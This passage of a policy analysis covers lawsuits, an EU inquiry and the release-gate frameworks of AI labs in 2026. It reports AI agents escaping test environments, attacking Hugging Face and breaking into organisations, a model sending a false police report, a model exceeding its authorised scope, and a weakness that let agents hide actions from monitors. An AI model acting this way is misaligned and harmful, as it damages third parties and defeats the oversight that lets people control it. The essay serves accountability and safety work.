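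The groups say the companies know that their systems do not consistently act as intended and that "there is no reliable method to control" them. The groups rely mostly on public statements by the companies' leaders. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a filing for its planned share sale in November 2026, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

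These statements are good evidence that the companies know their industry is dangerous, but they don't reliably show a knowing breach. Someone can think AI has a 25% chance of going terribly wrong without knowing that any current model fails any current rule. Punishing companies mainly for being frank about the risks would also be perverse, because their lawyers would tell them to stop speaking openly.

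The groups also list specific incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. These are more useful because the groups can ask what each company knew and what it did next. A company that left the same system running after such an incident would be easier to accuse of knowingly continuing.

The groups chose California's Unfair Competition Law partly out of necessity. SB 53 leaves its civil penalties to the Attorney General, and New York's act states that it creates no right for private parties to sue. The Unfair Competition Law allows private lawsuits, but only by someone who has lost money or property because of the challenged practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter the practice. The groups may be able to do that, but the companies will presumably dispute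 it before the court reaches the question of knowledge.

A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit. OpenAI told the state that every major laboratory has the same problem, but that argument will be of little use against these plaintiffs because they have sued five of the laboratories.

### The European inquiry

The European case is the least advanced. On 29 August 2026, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. Some of the requests concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring. The Commission did not name the companies that received them. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and other reports were covering an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

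On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission had received the companies' replies on 24 November. The companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

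Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the companies will probably be accused of failing to assess and reduce the risks of that research properly. This differs slightly from the position of the Commission official who accepted in October that the rules don't apply during testing. The Commission will have to argue either that Article 55 covered the tests from the start or that it began to apply when the agents escaped. The second argument is harder to use against a poor risk assessment, because the companies would have had to make that assessment before the escape.

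The Commission has also asked whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU. It evidently wanted more evidence in October, although its official had already said the Hugging Face attack affected the EU market.

There is very little public evidence that either company knew it was breaking European law. Anthropic blamed its three incidents on a configuration mistake by its testing partner, Irregular, which suggests carelessness more than knowledge. The companies' early reports to the Commission also weaken any claim that they hid the incidents. But negligence would be enough for a fine, so the Commission may never need to decide whether the companies knew they were breaking the law.

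The Hugging Face attack took place about three weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules, which could cause a further argument. The companies can say that nobody should be fined for something done before the power to fine existed, while the Commission can say that the duties themselves were already in force. The Commission could avoid the argument by concentrating on what the companies did after 2 August. KultureGeek reports that the Commission has asked them how they have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

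If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can test the models itself, and it can fine a company for giving it false or incomplete information. These powers may be useful even if the larger case fails. California's Attorney General says he is still waiting for a full list of OpenAI's incidents. A dated list would show what the company knew before July better than anything now public.

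## Release gates at AI companies

A dated list would also show which incidents happened before anyone at OpenAI had to approve the next step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that works as a release gate. At all three, the company's own people decide whether a model may pass.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a danger with no ready precedent, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

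OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model it rates Critical must also have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or their designee then decides whether to release the model.

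The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for a year at a time and can decide without it, because the group has no power to "filibuster". It is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", even though its job may be to disrupt a launch. A board committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives objectors some information to use.

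OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also commits OpenAI to record why it accepts the risk and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, which is a good rule for reopening a decision. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides. Its wording on risk tiers is soft. OpenAI uses them "where appropriate and practicable", which may help it answer the allegation about missing tiers, and it has set none for harmful manipulation.

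### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, relies heavily on regular publication. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company but does not treat them as hard commitments.

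Under the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a model. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. This gives the managers who want the release less control over the reviewer. But because the reports come only every few months, a review may come too late to inform a release decision.

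Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. In April 2026 it added a second kind of level, called "tracked", in some areas, according to a later update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" has to approve it before general availability, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. An outsider can't tell from that phrase whom to hold responsible. The *Frontier Safety Framework* now has a section on governance, but the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and finds little external accountability.

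| Part of a gate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | High and Critical thresholds, but no detailed safeguards for Critical in the 2025 text | Capability thresholds, with many safety goals that aren't firm commitments | Critical and tracked capability levels |
| Required evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports, some with outside review | Early-warning tests and a safety case |
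| Named decision-maker | The chief executive or a designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in the 2025 version | A "corporate governance body" |
| Default of "no" | Yes, and OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule this out | Weaker since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge | Yes for general availability |
| Route for exceptions | A clause on rivals' releases | An appendix on competitors | The governance body's judgement of acceptable risk |
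| Record | The advisory group's reasons, plus a public system card | Public Risk Reports, with redactions | The safety case, plus some public disclosure |
| Conditions that reopen the decision | Foreseeable conditions written into the justification | The next Risk Report | New test results as models improve |

OpenAI's release gate is the most complete as written, and it also has the most public evidence of what happened when a dangerous model reached it.

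### Pauses and a shelved release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, until the work met stricter security controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Under a default of "no", a company should pause like this without waiting for proof of danger.

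Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

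OpenAI also built a small gate into training. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for about 60 hours. A system that detected them immediately and met both deadlines would have stopped them within one hour. Detection is the hard part, but staff don't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before stopping it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

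The new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October. It maintains that no route let agents easily reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

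OpenAI set the conditions for resuming training and judged for itself that it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

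OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at three stages: research, internal use and release to customers.

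Anthropic also stopped work, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). This followed the discovery that its models had broken into three organisations during such evaluations.

These pauses are evidence that the companies will accept delay, but most came after a model had already got out, like grounding an aircraft fleet after a crash. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a release gate working, because a test result stopped a planned release before customers had the model.

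### Writing the criteria for Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical in cyber, the first model it had rated at that level, and began releasing it two days later. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching that point. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the document. The company's 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 update.

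That announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, has a section specifying the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that it satisfied the framework. But it set these requirements when it already had the model and wanted to release it. The safeguards may be excellent, but criteria are meant to be fixed in advance so that a company's wish to release a model can't influence them.

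A Critical rating doesn't rule out a release. On 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. The framework allows this because it counts restricting a model to trustworthy users as a safeguard. There is also a good reason for such a release, since OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla has started to fix, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The restriction is similar to an operating limit on an aircraft, and it protects people only while the customers stay as careful as OpenAI assumed. OpenAI plans to extend access to all approved customers of its security programme.

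### Gates that companies bypassed or moved

The clearest case of a company bypassing a release gate dates from 2022, when Microsoft ran small tests in India of its Bing search engine with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A joint safety board of the two companies was supposed to approve such uses first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had run the tests without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

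No law required the board's approval, so this wasn't a knowing breach of a legal requirement, but it does expose a practical weakness, because a board can refuse only the releases it hears about. At Hinkley Point, the reactor vessel could not move without three signatures. An AI company could do something similar by configuring its servers so that they can't run a model for outsiders until the right people have approved it.

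In the other cases, the company changed its own rule.

Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models is meant to stop people from stealing the files that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective on 14 May, changed the threats this standard had to withstand, excluding "sophisticated insiders", who are roughly employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the files. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard. Anthropic described the change as minor. One defence of the change is that a determined employee who needs access to do the job is much harder to stop than an outsider, though this was equally true when Anthropic wrote the earlier standard.

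OpenAI had changed its framework a month earlier. It may now adjust its own safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. The clause is therefore narrower than Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI might release a model posing a "critical risk" if a rival had already done so. Fortune also reported that safety experts disagreed about the changes.

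OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards reduce the risk less once a rival has raised the danger for everyone. This is sensible up to a point, since restricting a model achieves less if any criminal can already use an equally capable one without protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the whole update as containing "stronger requirements".

The clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard for the others. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI and another company both score 80, and a third company releases a model that scores 40. If both careful companies have this clause, each may drop to 41 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but each company could honestly conclude that its own small addition to the risk makes little difference.

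Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its 2025 policy had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

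### Changing a rule and breaking it

A company that changes its own rule before a release hasn't broken it. This is more than a technicality, because someone with authority made the change, outsiders can usually read it and object, and engineers sometimes learn that an old limit was wrong. Both 2025 changes also came before SB 53, the California law, bound developers to their published frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework could face a penalty, but one that changed the rule first would only have to publish and explain the change.

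For the people exposed to the model, though, changing a release rule can have the same effect as waiving it. This happens if the model would have failed the old rule, passes the new one, and is no safer than before. The company has then in effect given itself a waiver, but without an expiry date, extra precautions or a named person who signed it.

A useful test is whether the company would have made the change if no model had been waiting for release. Anthropic changed its insider rule eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, which is suspiciously close. If the model's protection already met the earlier standard, the change had no effect on that release, and Anthropic is in the best position to know whether it did. OpenAI's rival clause looks better on this test because it states an exception in advance, with conditions, and OpenAI can't use it secretly without breaking its own rule. Anthropic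 gave a general reason for its February 2026 change that does not depend on any one model, so the change was probably not a disguised waiver for a particular release. But it weakened the default for every later model, which may matter more.

A simple remedy would be to apply a looser rule only to models whose training starts after the rule changes. A company could still tighten its rules immediately. If it needed a looser rule for a model it already had, it could openly ask for a waiver.

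### Safety cases before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to training runs. This would be useful because a model can do damage before anyone considers releasing it.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is assessing four claims at OpenAI that could serve as the main headings of such a case: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims in full.

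Nobody can establish all of this before a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can show beforehand that the test environment will contain the model. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in September when the company set them to try, so an honest safety case written that summer would have had a gap on this crucial point. The developer would have to make its claims about the model's behaviour later, at set points during training, and stop the run if the evidence didn't support them.

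This proposal would mainly counter normalisation. People who have to write down why a run is safe cannot easily cite the last run's good luck as a reason, and the burden of proof stays with those who want to proceed. The proposal would do less to stop an executive who understands the safety case and overrules it. It could also turn into the sort of paperwork that failed to protect the Nimrod.

### Embedded evaluators

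Outside experts who work inside a company could reduce structural secrecy, because they can find a problem before several layers of management have summarised it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had promised something similar. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

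- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
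- Goodfire studies what happens inside a model during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The assessors have much more access than outsiders used to get, including to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, but far less than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards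 exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restriction on conversations is the most serious. A list of approved interviewees is likely to contain the people managers already consider relevant, and their answers can be wrong. At General Motors, investigators consulted the engineer responsible for the ignition switch, but he told them nothing relevant had changed. Assessors therefore need to hear from other people too, and a worried employee may not want to talk with company representatives present.

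The publication terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it heard from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal, though not what the information was, and explain how this limits the conclusions.

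Zvi concludes that the programme is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which seems right. The evaluators also have no announced power to stop a run or a release. They could show that managers had heard an objection, making that harder to deny later, but they couldn't make anyone act on it.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro.

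The board committee could be the useful part. At Volkswagen and Daihatsu there was no proof that the most senior people knew what their staff were doing, and an auditor who reports straight to directors would make such ignorance less likely. But if the company picks the auditor and can replace one who is too critical, the experiment in Gujarat suggests that the reports will understate the problems. The Accord would also do little to stop a company that expects to profit from an early release, because there is no fine for breaking a voluntary promise.

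### A gate before internal use

Another proposal is to move the gate from public release to internal use. OpenAI already requires High-level safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber capability. Its newer three-stage procedure goes further. Google DeepMind, by contrast, ties safety case approval to general availability, according to ConductAtlas's summary.

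Production pressure builds up at the last stage, as it did at Daihatsu, and an earlier gate would relieve some of it. Before an AI company uses a model internally, it has usually promised customers nothing, and its engineers have more time to fix the problems they find. Some pressure would remain, because researchers will be impatient to use a better model, particularly if it speeds up their own work.

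Even this gate would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. Testers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so the first gate has to cover the test environment. A company can check that environment with older models and human attackers before running a new model there. It can then rely on the test results at the gate before internal use.

### If competitors don't stop

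None of these proposals makes an early release less profitable, which critics of gates consider a decisive flaw. They argue that if one company waits while its rivals don't, customers move to the rivals and the public is no safer. The public may be less safe if the company that waited was the most careful. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures have their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas.

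The claim about safety needs more than the fact that rivals exist. Let $a$ be the chance that a company's model contributes to a disaster if released now, $b$ the chance after a delay to improve it, and $c$ the amount by which the delay raises the chance of a disaster from rivals' models. Waiting makes the world safer if

$$a - b > c.$$

Suppose a month's work would lower the company's own risk from 2% to 0.5%. Waiting is then worthwhile unless it raises the risk from rivals by more than 1.5 percentage points. The rivals' models are on the market either way, so this increase, $c$, covers only the extra harm from customers who switch or from rivals who speed up to take advantage of the delay. It is probably small for a month's delay but could be large for a pause of several years, because the careful company might lose its money, its best researchers and its influence over what others do.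 The objection is therefore much stronger against an indefinite pause by one company than against holding a model until it passes a test.

Events in 2026 fit this. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August and still began releasing Astra at the start of September. The 11-day pause later in September was also short, so we can't tell from either pause what a long delay would cost.

Every company in a race can also use the argument, and each is likely to think of itself as the careful one. If they all accept it, nobody waits, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. This is a good reason for a common rule. OpenAI has called for international standards to solve such "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Until a common rule exists, a competitor's behaviour is a reason to ask the legislature or the regulator for a change,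 but it doesn't excuse breaking a requirement that already binds the company.

California's law only partly solves the problem, because a company that promises a strict gate takes on a legal risk that a rival with vaguer promises avoids. A minimum standard for all developers would remove that disadvantage. It could be quite short, stating what a developer must test before training, internal use and release, what counts as failing, and whom outside the company it must tell about an exception before going ahead with the model.
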